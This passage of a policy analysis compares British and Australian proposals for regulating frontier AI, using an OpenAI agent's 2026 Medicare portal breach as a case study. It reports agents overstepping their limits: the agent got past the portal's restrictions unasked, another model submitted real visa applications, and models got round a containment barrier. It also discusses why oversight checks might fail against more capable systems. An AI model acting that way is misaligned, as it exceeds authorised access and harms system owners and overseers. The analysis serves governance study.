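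The former employees said that commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives discourage staff from raising concerns. The developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But each company applies its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it, according to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law.

The committee found ten gaps:

1. no definition of unacceptable harm and no threshold for acceptable risk
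2. no legal power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. too few controls on training, internal use and containment
5. no requirement to produce evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate rules on liability and redress
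10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new statutory regulator. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use. A high-risk system would need a new assessment if its abilities, safeguards or use changed materially.

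The fourth gap matters most for AGI because it concerns systems that a company has not released. The committee wants the safeguards to apply during development as well, and calls for "enforceable containment". This would presumably turn a company's own security practices into legal requirements, as British safety law did for laboratories working with recombinant DNA.

A regulator can enforce such rules only if it knows what is happening inside the laboratory. The committee also proposed compulsory reports of incidents and near misses, and protected channels for whistleblowers, which would both help. Through such a channel, an engineer who saw a model get past a barrier could tell the regulator even if managers preferred to keep quiet.

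The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The power to pause training would therefore apply mainly to work done in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The power to delay a release would reach further, because foreign companies want British customers. Neither power would do much about a foreign model whose weights anyone can download, and the committee notes that Chinese developers are publishing more of these models.

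For these reasons, the committee doubts that any single approach is enough. Besides targeted rules, it suggests a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The general duty would be useful for AGI because it could cover dangers that nobody foresaw when Parliament wrote the rules.

### Limits, evidence and enforcement

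Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. For example, ministers would decide how much help a model may give an amateur in carrying out a serious cyberattack. AISI would estimate how much a new model could help, and the regulator would stop the release if the model exceeded the limit.

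The main reason for the division is the committee's view that a government answerable to Parliament, not AISI's engineers, should decide how much risk the public bears. Harvey Brooks favoured a similar division for American reactors in 1956.

Keeping enforcement separate from AISI also protects the cooperation it depends on, because companies will probably tell testers more if those testers cannot fine them or shut down their products. The committee wants to protect AISI's voluntary access but also wants a legal power to obtain models. Both are possible if the regulator holds that power and uses it only when a company refuses AISI's request.

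Separating these roles should also make failures easier to trace. According to SCL, the committee wants companies, citizens and MPs to be able to find out who chose a limit and why, how to contest it, and who must respond when a developer exceeds it. After an accident, an inquiry could examine whether AISI had misjudged the model, ministers had set too loose a limit or the regulator had acted too late.

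The plan's weak point is its reliance on ministers, who also want AI companies to invest in Britain and so have a reason to set loose limits or delay setting any. Without limits, the regulator would have nothing to enforce. AISI answers to the same ministers, who could delay or soften inconvenient evidence. A bill could borrow from the Climate Change Act by giving ministers a deadline for setting the first limits, requiring AISI to publish its advice, and making ministers give public reasons for departing from it. The regulator should also be able to suspend a system in an emergency without waiting for ministers or AISI.

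### A single oversight body

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, had reported two months earlier, on 14 September. According to the committee, its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator to "set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules. That would combine work that the business committee wants to keep separate.

The body would be independent and have a statutory footing. Its proposed powers, as the two Mondaq summaries describe them, are wide:

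- test AI systems, and approve high-risk uses in advance
- block a launch or order a product off the market if it finds unacceptable risks
- write binding codes of practice and penalise companies that break them
- investigate, and keep a public record of incidents
- order remedies for individuals without making them pay prohibitive costs

The last power reflects the committee's starting point, the rights of people affected by AI systems. Someone who loses a job or a benefit because of an automated decision may not know that AI was involved, or which regulator to approach. The Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, while private companies do nearly all AI development. Existing law also puts most of the responsibility on organisations that use AI, not on those that build it. A single point of contact would help these people.

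A single regulator covering every sector is less obviously an improvement for AGI. A body that handled complaints about recruitment software, facial recognition and benefit decisions would have thousands of urgent cases, and could easily neglect a laboratory where nothing had gone wrong yet. Ludlam and colleagues, lawyers at Brabners, call such a regulator ambitious and warn that it could impose the same rules on fields as different as healthcare and legal services without understanding either. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

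In practice there would still be two bodies. The committee wants to keep AISI, establish it in law and require developers to submit new powerful models to it for testing. This would fix AISI's most serious weakness and is compatible with the business committee's plan. But both AISI and the oversight body would then test AI systems, so Parliament would have to specify whose judgement would prevail when they disagreed.

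### Prohibiting AGI

The human rights committee recommended that an AI bill prohibit certain uses of AI and the development of very powerful AI systems. Mondaq reports that the committee gave AGI and superintelligence as examples, because they may be able to evade effective human control. The details of all the prohibitions would be settled after a public consultation, the only condition Mondaq mentions. The committee's press release does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It lists subliminal techniques and inappropriate uses of profiling and biometric data as "potential areas for action".

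The recommendation would ban AGI in principle but leaves the scope of the ban to the consultation. The ban could cover only systems that people could lose control of, in which case a system with broadly human abilities and reliable safeguards might be legal. It could instead cover all AGI, but researchers disagree about how to define AGI. The first reading fits the committee's reasoning better, though an inspector would find it hard to apply to a model that a company had not yet trained.

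### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel had introduced a bill for a narrower ban six days before the committee reported. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would make it illegal to develop, deploy or operate artificial superintelligence in Britain. Offenders could face large fines or prison, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would also require the government to seek a global ban.

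The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition does not depend on test scores or computing power. This avoids the argument about what counts as human-level intelligence and focuses on the outcome that people fear. But the definition could also cover a fairly narrow system that was very good at hacking government networks. A developer also may not know whether a model has the ability until after training it, and would by then have committed the offence.

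The bill would have the authorities monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute materially to superintelligence. The obvious precursors, such as advanced chips, also run ordinary AI, so somebody would have to decide which uses were suspicious. The ban would therefore need an inspectorate much like the regulator the business committee wants.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, urged Burnham to support the bill, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

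Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government propose a new law in a short speech. Its second reading was due on 13 November. Such bills very rarely pass without government support, because ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable. This one has almost no chance of becoming law in its present form, but it has mainly shown that a ban has support in several parties.

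### The rejected kill switch

Parliament was already considering a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and in May Sobel had tried to add an emergency power for a minister to shut down a data centre or AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to reduce the danger and start monitoring for incidents before reopening. Operators would have received as much notice as possible and could have challenged a decision in the High Court.

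In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar "last resort" power in the Lords. The government rejected it on 11 September. A spokesperson argued that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them abroad (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026)).

A power over data centres in Britain would be useful even though it could not stop models run abroad. The stronger objections are that shutting down a data centre could cut off hospitals and banks that rely on it, and that a minister might misuse the power by acting on a false alarm. The exercises and the right to go to court would have reduced both risks.

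Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the power. But he argued in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that dependence on foreign technology already gives other governments and companies a kill switch over British infrastructure.

Ministers did not rule out all new powers. On 19 October they tabled their own amendment to help the government establish how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment is closer to accident investigation than to a power to halt. Later regulations will set out the details after consultation with industry.

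### Objections from industry

The technology sector usually complains that heavy regulation would stifle British innovation. Ludlam and colleagues argue more specifically that developers keep updating AI after release, so a product approved in January may be substantially different by June. The business committee's rule that material changes trigger a new assessment partly addresses this, but the regulator would have to define "material" carefully, because companies would spend much of their time waiting for permission if every small update counted.

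The committee also makes an economic argument for regulation. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee believes that businesses will adopt AI more readily if they trust it, and that Britain could sell its testing expertise abroad. The £400 billion estimate doesn't measure how much of that growth depends on a regulator.

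Some of the largest companies want binding rules. According to TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation*, OpenAI has called for national regulation with independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI wants the rules to apply to the biggest developers, not every small firm. Exempting small firms that work with ordinary models is sensible, because compliance costs burden small firms most.

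### International principles first

Burnham set out the government's alternative before the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact:

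- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first three overlap with the business committee's ten gaps. But the guardrails do not specify who could order a developer to stop or what would happen if it refused. AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and these could make the principles specific enough to check.

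Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. There is a case for this order, because Britain cannot regulate most frontier developers where they work, and a shared standard would give them less reason to avoid any one country. However, a useful compact needs the United States, and President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press. Even if the G20 agreed in November 2027, Parliament would still have to pass a law, so a regulator might not open until 2028 or later.

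The business committee had anticipated this argument and insisted that international negotiations must not delay safeguards at home. It asked the government to publish its objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, with named ministers and milestones. By convention, the government should reply to the whole report within two months, by 18 January 2027. An earlier deadline, for answering the human rights committee, passed on 14 November with no commitments from the government, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

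## What the designs have in common and where they differ

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal, and the company did not tell the government until September. The breach did little damage, but it is a good case for comparing the designs because emails, testimony and ministers' statements date almost every step.

### The Medicare portal breach

Researchers use the Medicare portal for aggregate figures on spending under Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent turned to the portal and retrieved files it had no authority to see. OpenAI's review "found no evidence of patient records being accessed", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks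 Australian government health portal* (2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" in KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). He was concerned that the agent had got past the portal's restrictions without being asked to.

Many of the dates below come from documents that a minister tabled in parliament, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported.

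- 18 June (19 June in Australia): The agent entered the portal. Australia's security agencies did not detect it.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, during a review of billions of test and training runs.
- Early September: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles and did not mention it. The company later said that Altman had not known, although others there had.
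- 10 September: OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the email the next day.
- 15 September: The agency confirmed the vulnerability.
- 19 September: The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- 24 September: The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public.

OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and 29 afterwards. A duty to report incidents quickly could have shortened only the last 29 days, because the earlier delay was a failure of detection.

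Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the authorities, and said they would welcome a law on it (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*).

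### Australia's response

Albanese ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the existing AI Safety Institute would assess models, but The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* listed evaluation among the regulator's tasks. The bill is due in 2027.

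The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. The federal police have not opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and say they never received a formal report of a crime.

A parliamentary committee followed with 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. They include a standing parliamentary committee on AI, deadlines for reporting incidents, and evaluators with "employee-like access" to laboratories. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using compulsory incident reports to impose penalties, though regulators could still penalise what they found through independent investigations. American law gives similar protection to people involved in air crashes, and Australia will need something like it if it creates the new offence.

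### Seven designs and one breach

The table assumes that each design applied to OpenAI's tests. Entries in italics are inferences about how the design would have worked in this case. The other entries follow from the rules or proposals described in earlier sections.

| Design | Who must be told, and how soon | Evidence it could demand | Could it halt the work? | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
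| Standing adviser, like the Climate Change Committee | Nobody | None from companies | No | Ministers, who must publish a reply |
| Licensing authority, like the British embryo authority | *The authority, by a deadline in the licence* | Records and access to premises | Yes, by suspending the licence | An appeals committee, then the courts on points of law |
| Containment committee, like those for recombinant DNA | *The committee, before the test began* | *The test plan, including trade secrets* | Only through a funder or safety inspectors | In the American case, the agency's director |
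| Investigation board, like the NTSB | *The board, once somebody recognised an accident* | Records, by legal right | No | Recipients can reject its recommendations |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Office, for serious incidents, but not the panel | None itself, but it can ask the AI Office to obtain documents | No, but it can send the AI Office an alert | The AI Office, within two weeks |
| Under secretary in the FRONTIER Act | *The under secretary*, within 72 hours, *if this counted as a critical safety incident* | Verifiers' reports and further assessments | No. The Secretary of Commerce could, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk | *The Secretary, or a president who dismissed the under secretary* |
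| Proposed British regulator | *The regulator*, by a deadline not yet set | Independent checks of safety claims | Yes, it could pause high-risk testing | Ministers, who would set the limits, *and the courts* |

A containment committee would probably have had the best chance of preventing the breach, because it would have examined the test beforehand. The recombinant DNA committees looked at what the organism was and how it might escape. By that standard, an agent with few safeguards and a live internet connection would have needed strict containment. A committee that judged tests by their purpose would have approved this one, because research on medical spending sounds harmless. Anthropic had a similar accident with an even more mundane task. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that was supposed to complete a practice visa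 form found the real one online and submitted 20 incomplete applications.

A licensing authority could have made the same containment a condition of the licence, but it would have had to foresee the need. OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the live internet only after these incidents, so an authority that licensed the company in early 2026 might well have accepted what was then normal practice.

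An investigation board would have started late because, unlike a plane crash, this breach went unnoticed outside OpenAI. Once it knew, a board could have established why the company took 29 days to send an email and why Australia's agencies missed the intrusion. It would also have published its findings, whereas the Australian government has not released its full review. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

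The reach of the FRONTIER Act would depend largely on what counted as an incident. California officials said that even the more serious Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold under the state's own law, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The Medicare breach presumably would not have met it either. An expert panel convened by California's governor wants to cut the reporting deadline to 48 hours and expand what developers must report (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). For the Medicare breach, the wider definition would matter more than the shorter deadline. GovAI recommends covering near misses and anything a model does during training, evaluation or internal use, which would have included that breach.

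The FRONTIER Act's power to halt would almost certainly not have applied, because the breach was far from catastrophic. The British regulator could pause high-risk testing even if no catastrophe was imminent, but only for tests within Britain's jurisdiction.

The EU's row is less hypothetical because its design already existed. The European Commission had appointed the panel by the time of the breach, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers ten days before the date by which OpenAI had recorded the breach. The panel could have voted for an alert once Albanese spoke publicly, but the Commission has not announced one. Even a successful alert could only have led the Commission to restrict the model in Europe, where OpenAI was not selling it.

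A standing adviser could not have done anything about this breach. It could have helped most by pointing out earlier that no law required companies to report such incidents and making ministers explain why not.

None of the seven designs would clearly have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia. They require reports to the regulator, so under the American bill the US government could have known within three days, but the Australian government would have had to wait for an American official to pass the message on. An AGI commission's statute should require a developer to notify the owner of any system its models enter without permission, wherever the owner is. The notice should go to a named official as well, because in this case it sat unread in a mailbox for a day and a half and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

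Australia has few ways to supervise tests abroad. Its government hopes to gain "access and influence" by attracting companies to train models in Australia. The parliamentary committee suggests that overseas laboratories could meet Australian requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. This seems more realistic, since Australia hosts little frontier development.

### How often regulators follow expert advice

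Several of these designs depend on an official taking the experts' advice. The US Food and Drug Administration offers some of the best evidence on how often that happens, because it asks committees of outside experts to vote on particular products and then makes its own decision.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes. The agency's action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22 per cent of cases, and in three-quarters of those the agency was more restrictive. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided.

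*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only drugs. The agency held 409 advisory committee meetings in that period, and its decisions matched 88 per cent of the votes on approval and safety that the researchers could compare. For new drugs, it granted approval after 97 per cent of favourable votes but withheld it after only 67 per cent of unfavourable ones.

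The studies therefore differ on whether the agency is stricter than its advisers, perhaps because the earlier one also covered medical devices. Both found that the agency agrees with its advisers much more than ministers agree with the Climate Change Committee. A drug committee answers a narrow question about one product, using trial results that the company had to submit, and its advice goes to an agency with the power to act on it. An AGI commission's advisers would probably be more persuasive if they voted on whether a particular model was ready for release than if they recommended general policies.

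The agency's agreement with its advisers does not prove that they influenced it, because its staff read the same trial results and might have reached the same decision alone. The 67 per cent figure matters most for AGI, because an adviser on dangerous systems is most useful when it says no. At the drug agency's rate, about a third of those warnings would not be followed.

### Why the checks might fail together

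All seven designs assume that some group of people can examine and judge the evidence about a system. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that apparently separate checks depend on this one ability and would fail together without it. The paper's main case is a superintelligent AI that holds limited powers of government, but Rost expects the same pattern wherever a system's abilities grow faster than its overseers' tools for understanding it.

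Central banks illustrate the normal situation. Bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but the gap is limited. A bank that is opaque about its reasoning may still have to testify to legislators, whose economists can help them assess the testimony. Everyone can see whether inflation has met its target, and politicians can eventually replace the bank's leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work.

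If the system were far more capable than its overseers, they might have its complete records and still be unable to follow them. They could question the system or the developer's staff, but they would be unable to tell a sound explanation from a plausible false one. They would not know when to impose a penalty, and the system might be able to evade it. Adding institutions would then improve safety less than it might appear to, because a licensing authority, an embedded evaluator and an investigation board could all clear the same system for the same mistaken reason.

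This conclusion is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate a system well enough to sustain the usual checks. Rost answers a related charge, that a superintelligent authority was bound to fail criteria drawn from democratic theory, by showing that the same criteria give mixed results for existing institutions. That is a fair defence of the criteria, but it doesn't establish when such a gap might appear or whether it would affect every kind of evidence at once. The claim that the checks share a single point of failure is more useful, because a designer can act on it now.

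The Medicare breach was a different kind of case, in which OpenAI's difficulty was finding one bad run among billions. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and people could understand what the agent had done once they found the record.

### AI-assisted review and fixed limits

AI can already help with the amount of material to be reviewed. OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that its models were helping it review about 50 petabytes of data for possible misbehaviour, using around 7,000 processors and costing more than $500,000 a day. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. No inspectorate could read that much material by hand, so a commission will need AI reviewers whether or not it accepts Rost's argument.

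AI-assisted review is a possible reply to Rost, but somebody must judge the reviewing model. A model trained in much the same way as the system it checks may have the same blind spots, and the outside evaluators who used AI agents to study the Hugging Face breach found that the agents' output was often wrong. Inspectors could test the reviewing model without understanding how it works by hiding known violations in the records and counting how many it finds. This would measure only how well it finds the kinds of misconduct that people have thought of.

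Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another and limiting a system's authority to areas where people can judge the results. Mutual checks would help if the systems had different weaknesses. Judging results is more dependable than mutual checks, but it does not suit decisions where the first bad result might be irreversible.

Fixed limits are a stronger reply because they replace much of the judgement with measurement. An inspector can confirm that a training cluster has no outside connection, or that 60 days have passed since a developer finished its last model, without understanding what the developer's models can do. The Californian panel recommended letting the government limit the use of AI to design AI. It also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which an inspector could compare with the limit. Warnock defended the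 14-day rule for embryos on similar grounds.

These checks would not fail for the reason Rost gives, but they could fail for others. Somebody still has to choose the limit, which requires judgement about systems that may not exist yet. A capable system might also get round a barrier that looked complete to the inspector, as OpenAI's models did before they breached Hugging Face. And developers will ask for exceptions, with technical arguments that officials may be unable to assess. The best time to set a limit is therefore while people can still understand the systems it covers.

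When experts cannot tell whether a system is safe, a developer who needs a license has to wait, while one subject only to a power to halt can continue working. But licensing gives this protection only if the authority is barred from approving applications on inconclusive evidence. The Atomic Energy Commission approved the Fermi reactor on such evidence.
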